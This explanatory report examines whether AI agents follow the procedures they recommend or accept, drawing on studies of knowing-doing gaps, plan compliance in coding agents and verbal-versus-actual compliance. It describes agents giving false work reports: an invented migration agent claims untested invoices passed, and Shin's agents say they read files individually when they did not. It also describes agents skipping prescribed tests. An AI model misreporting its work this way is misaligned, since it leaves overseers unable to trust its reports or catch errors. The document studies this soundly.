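# Do AI systems follow the working methods they recommend? Stated procedure and actual behaviour across sessions

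## What does it mean for an AI system to work the way it says it should?

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and produces text to follow it. Language models write letters, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long jobs such as building or repairing software. When asked how to run a large software project, a model will usually recommend keeping written notes, working in small steps and testing each result before anyone calls the work finished. The model may not follow this advice when it does the job itself. People can check, because the software around the model usually keeps a log of what happened. Most of the evidence comes from programming for this reason, and some of it may not apply to work that leaves less of a record.

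### What an agent has in front of it

A language model alone only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a university textbook, defines agents as things that perform actions, observe the effects and adapt what they do in response. An *agent* here is a language model that does this through tools, reading files or running commands in repeated steps towards a goal. The textbook describes an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the ordinary code around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory.

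Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program. The harness sends the model the request and some standing instructions. The model replies with a request to open a file. The harness opens the file and calls the model again with the instructions, the user's request, the model's first reply and the contents of the file. The cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message.

The harness has to send everything again each time because the model keeps nothing between calls. Van Duijn and colleagues write the model as a function, *f(p) → a*, which takes a prompt *p* and returns an answer *a*. The call doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so anything the model needs from an earlier call must be in the new prompt. A chatbot appears to remember the conversation only because software adds the earlier turns to each new prompt, out of the user's sight.

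There is a limit to how much text a model can take into account at one moment, and that text is its *context window*. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the window of its coding agent, Claude Code, as holding everything that Claude knows about the session, from the user's instructions to the files it has read and its own responses. (The model also has whatever training left in it. It needs no file to tell it what a database is.)

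A *session* is one continuous run or conversation, and its *trajectory* is the logged sequence of messages, tool calls and results. Usage varies, and Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* uses "session" to mean the log itself. The post also distinguishes the log from the context window. When a long job outgrows the window, the harness trims old material or replaces it with a summary, which engineers call compaction. The log can still hold everything, but the model has only what remains in the window. Someone who reads the trajectory afterwards may therefore see an instruction or a failed test that was no longer in the model's context when it wrote its closing message.

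The break is sharper between sessions, because each Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window. Without some aid, each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", as Anthropic put it in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*. Anthropic lists two things that carry knowledge across. One is the *context file*, a file of standing instructions, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness loads at the start. The other is a set of notes that the agent writes for itself. The agent does not save notes in every session, and the harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index, whichever comes first, so the agent has to open the more detailed notes on its own initiative.

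An AI agent that resumes a job on Tuesday still has its general knowledge of good practice from training, but it doesn't know whether it followed that practice on Monday unless its context window includes a record of what it did.

### Stated procedure, enacted procedure and work report

A *stated procedure* is a way of working that a system describes, agrees to or announces, which are quite different acts.

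A model that answers a question about method is giving advice, without promising to follow it. It may also have a human team in mind, and we can learn little about how an agent should behave from a recommendation to hold a weekly meeting. A user can also give the agent a procedure, in conversation or through a context file, and the agent can accept it. Acceptance is closer to a commitment, though it is often only implicit, since an agent may load a file of rules and start work without mentioning them. Finally, an agent can announce a plan for the job at hand, listing the steps it is about to take. A plan is the most specific of these statements, so it is the easiest to check against the log.

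The *enacted procedure* is what the agent did, as recorded in the log. One can compare it with the advice, the accepted rules or the plan. One can also compare it with the *work report*, which the agent usually writes when it finishes to describe what it did and what it established. An agent may ignore its plan and still describe the result honestly, or follow the plan exactly and claim a test that it never ran.

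Studies often make only one of these comparisons, so their results may not apply to the others. An experiment that gives agents a list of required steps and checks the log for them measures *process compliance*, which is how far the enacted procedure contains the required steps in the required order, whether or not the result is correct. It does not measure whether the agents would have taken those steps unprompted. Obeying a user is also different from following one's own advice. For example, an agent that would advise anyone who asked to run the tests before committing must go against that advice to obey a user who writes "commit every change at once, without running the tests".

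Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, formalise the general problem. Let *D* be a set of the model's ordinary inputs and outputs, and let (*x*, *y*) be a question about its behaviour together with the model's answer. A consistency function φ scores whether the answer fits *D*, in a simple version giving 0 for a fit and −1 for a mismatch. Standard training mostly scores each output alone, so it can reward a sound answer about testing and, separately, a sound piece of code without comparing the two.

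Under this formula, developers can close the gap either by training the model to describe its behaviour correctly or by training it to behave as it describes. When applied to working habits, the two approaches produce very different agents. An agent that says "I often skip the tests", and does often skip them, is consistent. It is not a good worker, but a user who knows its habits can at least run the tests himself.

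### A constructed example: one migration in three sessions

The following case is invented, but its setup is realistic. Anthropic describes a similar experiment in which one agent split a product specification into a list of tasks and another built one feature at a time, leaving files for the next session.

A firm wants to move its customer, order and invoice records from an old database to a new one. The manager asks an agent how to do it. The agent recommends keeping a notes file, moving one table at a time, and testing each table after the move by comparing row counts and totals in the two databases. The manager copies this advice into the context file and adds her own rule that no table counts as done until its test passes.

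In the first session, the agent agrees to the procedure, moves the customers table, tests it and records in the notes that it passed. At the start of the second session, the agent plans to move the orders, test them, update the notes and stop. It moves the orders, and they pass their test. Then it runs the same script on the invoices, but it neither tests them nor updates the notes before the session ends. It starts the third session with the context file and a notes file that mentions only customers. It finds all three tables full in the new database and writes to the manager that the migration is complete and every table has passed its test.

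This job shows every kind of mismatch. The agent departed from its announced plan by not stopping after the orders, though the manager's rules do not mention stopping. It broke a rule it had accepted by treating the invoices as done without a test. Skipping the test also contradicted its original advice, but the manager had turned that advice into an instruction, so this job cannot show whether the agent follows its advice unprompted. To find that out, a researcher would have to ask for the advice in one session and set the job in another, with no context file.

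The work report contains a false statement about the invoices. Its statement about the orders is true, as the log of the second session shows, but nothing available in the third session showed that the test had passed. A researcher who only compared the claim about the orders with the full log would mark it correct. If the script worked, an inspection of the finished database will also find nothing wrong with the invoices, however poor the process compliance was.

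### The human precedent

People can also work differently from how they say they do. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how professionals learn, distinguished in *Theory in Practice* (1974) between a person's *espoused theory* and his *theory-in-use*. *Implications of Argyris & Schon's Theory in Practice* (Gall, 2001) reproduces passages that define the espoused theory as the answer someone gives when asked how he would behave in certain circumstances, and the theory-in-use as what actually governs his actions. The two may conflict, and he may not be aware of it. Asking him will not reveal his theory-in-use, so an observer has to infer it from his behaviour, much as a linguist infers grammar from speech.

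*The Executive Mind and Double-Loop Learning* (Argyris, 1982) describes an exercise in which fifteen senior officers of a large corporation read what an executive, Y, had said to an older colleague whose work had declined. They found Y blunt and one-sided, and said he should listen and not pass judgement unilaterally. Argyris then had them write out the conversation in which they would tell Y this. Five told him directly and ten used leading questions. Either way, they passed judgement on Y unilaterally and did not draw him out, apparently without noticing that they were doing what they had just advised against. Argyris reports the same result from 27 groups, slightly under 1,000 people in all.

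This evidence has limits. The officers wrote imaginary dialogues, and Argyris supplied much of the interpretation of how Y would take them. The overview *Chris Argyris*, on the education site infed.org, adds that Argyris or his associates did the vast majority of the research on the models of behaviour he built on such findings. His explanation also relies on habits that people absorb in childhood, so it may not apply to a language model. We can still use his method of writing down what the subject says it would do and then looking at what it does.

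A more ordinary human parallel may fit AI systems better. Van Duijn and colleagues use the term *knowing-doing gap* for cases in which a model produces the correct algorithm for a problem and then fails to follow it. They point out that most of us can explain long division and still slip when we divide 12345 by 42. We slip because explaining a procedure and carrying it out are different tasks, not because we are being defensive.

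### Why it matters to someone who delegates

The manager in the example handed over the migration so that she would not have to watch it. She relied on the stated procedure as a reason to expect good work, and on the report to decide what to check herself. If the system followed a different procedure, she has less reason to expect good work than she thinks. If the report is also wrong, she does not know this, and she will spend her checking time on something other than the invoices. A later session may make things worse, since it can read a sentence such as "all tables verified" in the notes and treat it as fact.

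Argyris recounts a case in which managers softened their reports to avoid upsetting those at the top. Lower-level managers had known of an error for several years before it came into the open, and it cost millions of dollars and led to the closure of major facilities. An AI agent's reports can mislead readers in the same way, even if the agent has no such motive.

Wording a procedure more firmly does not ensure that the model will follow it. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that the model treats context files as "context, not enforced configuration", with no guarantee of strict compliance. For a step that must run at a fixed point, such as a check before every commit, Anthropic recommends a hook, which is a command that the harness executes regardless of what the model does.

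Departing from a procedure is not always a mistake, and sometimes an agent only appears to depart from it because the instruction never reached the model. By default, Claude Code ignores a project's AGENTS.md if there is a CLAUDE.md in the same directory or above it, so a manager who wrote her rules in AGENTS.md would see the agent break rules it had never received. Anthropic also warns that if two files conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. It will then appear to have disobeyed the other.

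Prescribed steps can also become unnecessary. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared the limit of its context window, so they added context resets to the harness. A later model, Claude Opus 4.5, did not do this, and the resets had become "dead weight". A rule in a context file can outlive its purpose in the same way, and an agent that skipped it would score lower on process compliance without doing the job any worse.

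Much then depends on whether the agent discloses the change. *Chris Argyris* holds that a gap between what people espouse and what they do is not a problem as long as the two remain connected, because the gap gives them something to reflect on. In delegated work, the agent's report provides that connection. Suppose that the new database in the example rejected any batch of invoices whose count or total did not match the old one. The separate test would then add nothing, and the agent would serve the manager well by skipping it and explaining why, but if it reported that the test had passed, it would still be telling her something false.

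## Can a model state the right method and still act against it?

An agent that skips a test in the middle of a long job may have forgotten the rule, misread the state of the work or failed to act on what it knew. These causes are easier to tell apart in a single decision, so researchers look for the knowing-doing gap by giving a model one situation and one choice, then checking whether it knows what to do and what it picks.

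### The button experiment

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between stating the right method and following it, using a standard test called the multi-armed bandit problem. A player faces several buttons, or "arms". Each gives a random reward around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. The player has only 50 presses to divide between learning what the buttons give and pressing the one that has given the best rewards so far.

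The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, is a well-known way to do this. It gives every button a score and presses the button with the highest:

score = *m* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *m* is the button's average reward so far, *n* is the number of times the player has pressed it, and *t* is the total number of presses across all buttons. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. A button that nobody has pressed has *n* = 0 and an infinite bonus, so a player following the rule presses every button once before starting to compare them.

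Suppose there are two buttons. The player has pressed red four times for an average reward of 0.6 and has never pressed blue. Red scores 0.6 + √(2 ln 4 / 4), or about 1.43, and blue's score is infinite. A player following the rule presses blue, while a greedy player presses red again. If blue then gives a reward of 0.2, red scores about 1.50 and blue about 1.99. The player following the rule presses blue a second time, even though red's average is three times as high, because one poor result is not much evidence about blue.

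Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write down the UCB algorithm, compute every button's score and act on the scores. It played 64 games of 50 presses. They counted the model as knowing what to do if the button it scored highest also had the highest correct score. They didn't require exact arithmetic, because the model struggled with logarithms and square roots. They classed a press as optimal if it went to the button with the highest correct score, and as greedy if it went to the highest-scoring button already tried. A press that fitted both descriptions counted as optimal, so a press could count as greedy only while some button was still untried.

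The model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time by the main text and 89% by the appendix. Yet even with correct reasoning it made the greedy choice in 58% of cases and the optimal one in 21%. (The paper's introduction puts the greedy share at 64%.)

Schmied and colleagues print one of these responses in full. The model calculates scores for blue and green, gives every untried button an infinite score, and writes that it will explore those buttons later. It then writes that green has the highest score and presses green. The model pressed the button it had named, but naming green contradicted the scores it had written a few lines earlier.

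The researchers also tried to fix the problem by fine-tuning the two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, through reinforcement learning. The models wrote out their reasoning and pressed a button, and the training favoured whatever had led to higher rewards. Afterwards, both models lost less reward relative to the best possible play. In games with ten buttons, the share of buttons the smaller model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Before training, it had tended to press whichever button appeared most often in the record of past presses, even when that button gave poor rewards. It did this less after training. When the researchers added a bonus reward for each new button, the share of buttons tried rose from about 50% to 70%.

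According to the abstract, this training narrows the knowing-doing gap. That may well be true, but the researchers measured the gap only on the 27-billion-parameter model without this training, and they report no measurement after training. A much simpler change helped that model a great deal. When the software made it try every button once at the start, it performed nearly as well as the UCB rule, so it could mostly use the information once it had it.

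Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so these percentages may not hold for current systems. Later studies have looked for the same kind of gap in newer models, using different tasks and finer measurements.

### Correct reading, wrong action

Two such studies appeared in October 2026. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It received the whole grid at every step, so it did not need to remember anything. A bad move could still come from a wrong belief about the grid, a preference for the wrong square, or a failure to choose the move that matched the model's belief and preference.

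To separate these, the researchers trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read the agent's position and the state of the key and door from the model's internal activations. That gave them an estimate of its beliefs. They estimated how much it valued each square from the moves it chose. The belief-action gap *R* combines the two:

*R* = max over *a′* of E[*g*(*a′*)] − E[*g*(*a*)]

Here, *a* is the move the model made, *g*(*a*) is the estimated value of the square it leads to, and E averages over the states the model might be in according to its estimated beliefs. The first term is the same average for the best available move, *a′*. If *R* is zero, the model made the best move given its estimated beliefs, even if those beliefs were wrong.

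Over 3,194 moves, *R* averaged 0.467 when the model had to answer at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. Reasoning made its moves fit its beliefs better, but surprisingly, the beliefs became harder to read. The probes found the agent's exact square in 34.8% of held-out cases before reasoning and in 13.1% after it, so the better fit did not come from a more accurate representation of the grid, or at least not from one the probes could detect.

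I would be cautious about relying on the size of this gap, which is a reason to look at how well the value estimates worked.

They predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while random guessing among four directions would be right 25% of the time. Three moves give more direct evidence. In each, the model walked into a wall, but when the researchers asked it separately about the same grid, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three hand-picked cases cannot show how common this is, and a direct question may prompt a model to work out something it had not worked out when it moved.

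The model's written reasoning did affect its moves. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning and inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, its preference switched every time. When the probability was 95% or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases, compared with 9.6% overall for a neutral sentence. However, the model's preference had typically settled by about halfway through the reasoning.

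Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, ran a much broader study, testing seventeen fast systems and a reasoning model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 19,663 situations from text games, customer service, tool use, web browsing and coding. Most of the fast systems are "System One" models, which pick from a list of possible actions in a single pass and write no reasoning. For each situation, the researchers asked for the next action and, separately, for facts with known answers, such as whether the last action had succeeded.

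Among the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. These systems get all the facts right most of the time, so most of their errors will fall in those situations even though factual mistakes make wrong actions more likely. JEV, a commercial System One model, chose wrongly in 21% of the situations where it had every fact right and in 38% of those where it had a fact wrong. Getting every fact right would still have left JEV with most of its errors.

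Some of the actions scored as errors were not mistakes. In the three text games, the researchers could calculate whether a "wrong" action was as good as the listed one. It was for 34% of the errors GPT-6.1 made after a correct reading in one game, 64% in another and 96% in the third. In customer service, many managers would see some of the actions scored as failures as checking. GPT-6.1 often wrote to the user or looked something up again when the answer key expected it to go ahead with a change, typically one the user had just confirmed.

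A deeper problem with inferring a knowing-doing gap from correct answers is that the facts may not settle what to do. Li and colleagues therefore built 1,200 situations in which the facts did settle it. Each had an ordered list of four rules and an instruction to apply the first one whose condition held. The factual questions covered all four conditions and two facts irrelevant to the rules. JEV answered the questions about the conditions almost perfectly, and when given only the facts, it chose the right action every time. But when it had to choose an action based on the full log of events, which required both steps, its accuracy fell to 79.1%.

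The cause differed by system. JEV and Qwen3.8-27B had trouble gathering evidence scattered through the log, and a short summary of the relevant facts brought both back to about 97% accuracy. Clef, Cloudflare's model, tended to act on true facts that were irrelevant to the rules, and removing those facts raised its accuracy by 33 points. GPT-6.1, the only system that reasoned before answering, made only 86 errors. It had misread at least one relevant fact in 60 of them, so the old explanation that errors come from misreading the facts mostly held for GPT-6.1.

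In household tasks in a text game, giving JEV the facts it needed for a decision raised its accuracy by 5.3 points, while telling it the next sub-goal, such as finding an object or taking it to the sink, raised it by 16.3. JEV had often picked the wrong sub-goal. But in 37% of its errors on these tasks, it gave both the facts and the correct sub-goal when asked separately, then chose an action that didn't pursue that sub-goal. This is the study's closest example of a model stating the right method and acting against it.

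### When the measurement creates the gap

Before comparing what a model says with what it does, a researcher has to establish what it said. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, shows how much can go wrong in this step. Wang had language models play Texas Hold'em poker against each other. Some reasoned in writing, stated their choice on a line marked as the decision, and then gave the action in a form the game software could execute.

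Wang first used a program to compare each model's stated decisions with its actions. The program searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one as the decision. By this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its stated decision 26.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 22.0%. When Wang read the decision from the marked line instead, the figures fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The program had often recorded an option the model was still considering as its decision, and it had found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses.

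The low figures also need careful reading, because the marked line comes just before the action in the same response. They show that a model will act on a decision it has just stated, which is a much easier test than keeping to a decision through an afternoon's work.

Wang found a larger failure one step earlier, between the reasoning and the decision. In poker, equity is the chance of winning the hand, and pot odds are the cost of staying in as a share of the pot after paying it. Wang's rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. The models had to write out both numbers, the rule and their decision. In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, copied out the rule, and called when it should have raised. Haiku explained that its hand was only marginal against several opponents.

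Decisions that contradicted the rule in this way made up 11.3% of Haiku's fully readable decisions and 3.1% of those of DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They were one of three sources of error, and the mix depended on the model:

| Source of the wrong decision | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of equity off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
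| Decision contradicts the written rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close call near a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Of Haiku's 218 departures from the rule, 99.5% were on the cautious side. If it had only been bad at comparing numbers, it would have erred in both directions. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats cut the departures from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so it was able to follow the rule more often than it did without that instruction.

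It is less clear whether Haiku should have followed the rule. The rule is crude, and Wang acknowledges that it is not optimal poker. A human player might also hesitate to raise with a weak hand against several opponents. Some of Haiku's decisions may have been good even though they contradicted its rule.

Wang claims only that one plausible way of reading decisions out of prose inflated this gap more than tenfold, not that other published gaps are artefacts. Still, any reported gap raises the question of whether the model stated its decision in a fixed form or the researchers inferred it from running text. This is less of a concern for the other three studies, because a careless parser can hardly account for their results. Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2 mark off its computed scores and name its button in a set format. Li and colleagues' fast systems chose from a list, and gpt-oss-20b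 answered the questions about walls with fixed labels.

Wang's other finding may change how we read them, though. In the response that Schmied and colleagues print, Gemma 2 pressed the button it had named, but its conclusion didn't follow from its scores, and Wang found most of the trouble at that same step. One response can't show that the others were like it, but if many were, comparing the model's announced choice with its action would have found almost nothing wrong. If the migration agent had written that the invoices had no test, that the script had worked for the orders, and that the migration was therefore complete, its closing message would have matched its stated conclusion, but that conclusion wouldn't have followed from the first two statements.

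Stated values and character traits raise the same problem, but they are harder to test because they rarely determine a single correct action. Wang told one player at each table to be "tight-aggressive", meaning to play few hands but play them forcefully. Haiku agreed with the reference strategy in 55.5% of decisions with this instruction and 53.1% without it. Wang takes this as a hint that the assigned character barely affected play, but a player could change style considerably and agree with the reference just as often. Wang also cites a marketplace experiment by Anthropic in which telling agents to negotiate more aggressively made little difference to the outcomes. This is suggestive, but an agent could negotiate more aggressively and still not get a better price. A personality questionnaire records only what a model says about itself, so a proper test needs situations in which the value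 determines the action, as the rules did in Li and colleagues' constructed cases.

### From one choice to a way of working

In one set of customer-service cases, Li and colleagues changed a single field in a record so that company policy now required a different action. JEV, Clef, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B answered every factual question about the changed records correctly. Yet each switched actions in only 22% to 57% of 83 matched cases. Eikos-27B, the best of the fast systems on this test, switched in 72%. An agent doing delegated work would make much the same mistake if it read in its notes that a table had no test and marked the table as done anyway.

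Fourteen of the fast systems also chose wrongly in the same 141 situations, despite getting every fact right. By chance, we would expect no situations in which all fourteen did this. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 40% of those 141 situations, compared with 88% overall. If working habits fail in a similar pattern, a second agent asked to check the first may overlook the same step.

But a single decision leaves out much of what a working habit requires. All four studies presented the model with a choice, whereas an agent halfway through a migration has to recognize for itself when to run a test. The models had also just seen the rule. Gemma 2 received its instructions again at every press, and the poker players wrote theirs out a line or two before deciding, while an agent may have read the manager's rule hours and many files earlier. The studies' conditions should have made it easier to follow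 a known rule, and models still failed. That is some reason to expect trouble in longer jobs, but it gives no estimate of how much.

Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 which algorithm to use, and Wang supplied the poker rule word for word, so both experiments tested whether a model carries out a method it has been given. That is closer to following a manager's context file than to following its own advice. Researchers have to examine whole trajectories to learn whether an agent keeps to a procedure over many steps, including one it planned itself.

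## Do agents follow the steps they plan or agree to?

Programmers often fix a bug by finding the faulty code, writing a test that fails because of the bug, changing the code, and rerunning the test, in that order. Developers of programming agents write much the same plan into the agent's instructions. The agent must follow this plan while files, error messages and its own earlier reasoning fill the context window, and the harness usually doesn't stop it from skipping a step.

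Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how well agents keep to such a plan. They analysed 21,120 attempts by agents to fix problems that users had reported in real software projects. All the agents used the SWE-agent harness with one of four models. The standard plan had four phases. In navigation, the agent finds and reads the relevant files. In reproduction, it writes a test that fails on the faulty code, which confirms that it has found the fault. It then patches the code, and in validation it reruns its tests and writes more to check the repair.

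The agents did not write this plan or have to say they accepted it, so the experiment is closer to giving agents a manager's context file than to having them follow a plan they announced themselves.

### Scoring a trajectory

Liu and colleagues used a program to label each action with a phase. Reading a file counted as navigation, a new test before any change to the code as reproduction, and a new test after a change as validation. Wang's poker experiment showed that a program can easily misread what a model did, so these labels needed checking. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels. Agreement between the three sets of labels was 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The sample contained one action from every phase of each of 80 trajectories, so this is good evidence that the program labels steps correctly,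 but weaker evidence that it never overlooks one.

Liu and colleagues then calculated three scores:

phase compliance = planned phases that appear in the trajectory / phases in the plan

order compliance = planned phases that first appear in the right relative order / phases in the plan

phase fidelity = phases in the plan / all different phases in the plan or the trajectory

Overall compliance is the geometric mean of the three measures (the cube root of their product), so a high score on one cannot fully make up for a very low score on another.

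In one trajectory, the agent began with a reproduction test and kept rewriting it until step 4. It first read the code at step 5, first edited it at step 8 and first validated the edit at step 10. In the plan's order (read, reproduce, edit, validate), the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. All four phases appear, so phase compliance is 1. Order compliance is based on the longest series of these numbers that rises from left to right, skipping any that don't fit. Here that is 1, 8, 10, three of a possible four numbers, so order compliance is 3/4. In another trajectory, the agent read files for three steps, patched the code at the fourth and submitted the result. It completed two of the four phases, so phase compliance is 1/2. Neither patch solved the problem.

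If neither agent did anything outside the plan, their overall scores are about 0.91 and 0.63. An agent can therefore score about 0.63 without running any tests.

The scores also miss some skipped steps, because they count only the first appearance of each phase. An agent that patches the code, tests it, patches it again and submits without another test gets a perfect score. The migration agent from the first section would get full marks for testing because it tested the customers and the orders, even though it never tested the invoices. But an agent's fidelity score drops if it does something useful that the plan leaves out, such as running the project's existing tests.

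### What the four models did

The main experiment used 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of reported software faults. Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral, nearly always went through the four phases in order and lost points mainly by doing more than the plan required. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan, but it often left out phases or took them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least with the plan.

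The table below comes from a version of the experiment in which the harness repeated the standard plan every five steps. Without these reminders, overall compliance was similar for every model except DeepSeek-V3, which scored lower. In each cell, the first number is for problems the agent solved and the second for problems it did not.

| Model | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall |
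|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.92 / 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 / 0.28 | 0.59 / 0.28 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.42 |

Under the standard plan without reminders, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small complied significantly more on problems they solved than on problems they failed to solve. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5 mini complied slightly more on the problems it failed to solve, but that difference could also be due to chance. Even for DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, the correlation doesn't show that missing phases caused failure, because an agent that gets stuck early will both miss phases and fail.

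### Removing and changing the plan

Changing the plan gives better evidence, because the same agents face the same problems with different instructions. Removing the plan altogether comes closest to showing how an agent works unprompted. When Liu and colleagues did this, every model solved fewer problems. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini solved only slightly fewer and still worked in roughly the standard order, though GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction. The two DeepSeek models largely stopped testing when they were no longer told to do it, and mostly just read some files and patched the code.

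DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least, but its performance dropped the most without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan guided its reasoning even when it skipped some steps.

Overall, an incomplete plan hurt performance more than having no plan. With only the reproduction phase deleted, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often still wrote a reproduction test, but less consistently than with no plan, and both solved notably fewer problems. Leaving a step out of a list seems to partly discourage an agent from taking it, which is a concern for anyone who writes a short context file and trusts the agent to fill in the obvious steps. Deleting the validation phase badly hurt the performance of GPT-5 mini, which relied on that phase to catch bad patches. It had little effect on DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation when left to itself.

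DeepSeek-R1 complicates this comparison because its results under the altered plans reflect how easily it broke in this harness more than its tendency to follow a procedure. When the plan left out the reproduction step, the model produced malformed tool calls on 349 problems and repeated the errors until the run ended. The same thing happened on 413 problems when the researchers only added a closing summary to the standard plan.

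Adding a closing summary caused the other models little difficulty. Running the project's existing tests at the start and again at the end was a more demanding addition. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often ran those tests already, so little changed. DeepSeek-V3 completed little more than half of the six phases and solved fewer problems, probably because the long output of the early test run led it to set up the test environment instead of looking for the fault.

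These findings suggest that agents follow a step most reliably when they would have taken it anyway. The reordered plan, in which Liu and colleagues told agents to patch the code before writing the reproduction test, tests this directly. Devstral-small, which had followed the standard plan almost perfectly, still wrote the test first. On the problems it solved, its phase compliance was 0.99 and its order compliance was 0.75, the order score an agent gets if it ignores the new order every time. Much of its near-perfect record under the standard plan must therefore have come from the plan matching its habits. A user who sees an agent follow a familiar procedure learns little about whether it will follow an unfamiliar one.

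### Reminders and harder problems

If agents drift from the plan because later text buries it, repeating it should help. All four models solved more problems when they were reminded of the plan every five steps. The improvement held when the researchers kept only the problems on which a model gave the same result in three separate runs.

However, compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3. The other three models did better without following the plan more closely, at least by this measure. Liu and colleagues report that reminders stopped agents from wandering into irrelevant parts of the project. That could explain the result, because an agent that wanders for twenty steps between two phases gets the same compliance score as one that goes straight from one to the next. The experiment therefore does not show that reminders help mainly by preventing skipped steps.

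The researchers also ran the experiments on SWE-bench Pro, a collection of harder problems that the models are less likely to have seen in training. Compliance fell by 13% on average across all the agents and plans. The DeepSeek models in particular alternated between reading and patching without reaching validation. But this average is based on only 31 of the 266 available problems. The models solved so few that the researchers kept only those that at least one model had solved under the standard plan. The sample therefore leaves out the hardest problems, and we can't tell from it whether the agents complied less because the work was difficult or because it was unfamiliar.

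### When leaving the plan was sensible

Some of these departures look like good judgement. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction on easy problems, where the user had often identified the fault's location, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, as an experienced programmer might. Writing the test before the patch, as Devstral-small did, also made sense because a test written afterwards cannot help to locate the fault.

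The standard plan sometimes hindered the agents. Without it, GPT-5 mini solved 34 problems that it had failed to solve with it, Devstral-small 28, DeepSeek-V3 23 and DeepSeek-R1 11. Most of these gains came from chance variation between runs, and the figures fell to 4, 16, 4 and 7 after the researchers excluded problems with unstable results. In the cases they inspected, the agent following the plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing the code but could not pass it, while the same model without the plan skipped the test and submitted a correct patch. Liu and colleagues consider it a real possibility that the model remembered the patch from its training data rather than working it out.

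They conclude that developers should use compliance as a warning signal and not try to maximise it. That seems right, but their scores don't record whether an agent explained why it departed from the steps.

The scores also may not describe current systems, because DeepSeek-V3 dates from December 2024 and the other three models from 2025. Newer models may well still depend on habit, because they too learn ways of working in training.

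### Agreeing to a method and then not using it

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the agents could ignore the plan without having promised to follow it. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, looked for explicit agreement. An agent had to check fifty files by reading each one individually, but it also had a tool that could process them all in a single call. Six models each did the task ten times under each of four framings, for a total of 240 sessions. The default framing was "check these files". The others added that the work was for a senior auditor, that the deadline was tomorrow, or that the agent must not read the files in a batch.

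Shin scored what the agent said separately from what it did. A session counted as verbal compliance if the agent wrote that it was following the user's method. Shin used the log of tool calls to determine actual compliance. The compliance gap is the verbal compliance rate minus the actual compliance rate. Shin also calculated the percentage of the fifty files that the agent read individually in each session, which the table shows.

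| Model | Default | Senior auditor | Deadline tomorrow | No batch reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 31 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 60 | 70 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 62 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

In all 60 default sessions, the agents read none of the files individually, yet they claimed to follow the method in at least 90% of those sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 made this claim in all ten of its sessions, a gap of 100 percentage points between its claims and its behaviour.

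The rest of the table makes this result hard to interpret. Under a deadline, the share of files read individually rose from zero to an average of about 75%, even though time pressure should encourage shortcuts. That was higher than under the explicit ban on batch reading. GPT-4o read none of the files individually when told not to batch them, but nearly half when told to hurry. Shin doesn't explain this. The default wording may have left the method less clear than the other framings did. If the model was told little more than "check these files", using the batch tool was reasonable, though claiming to have read each file separately would still be false. At the least, the 0% figure should not be quoted as a measure of how often AI systems ignore instructions about method.

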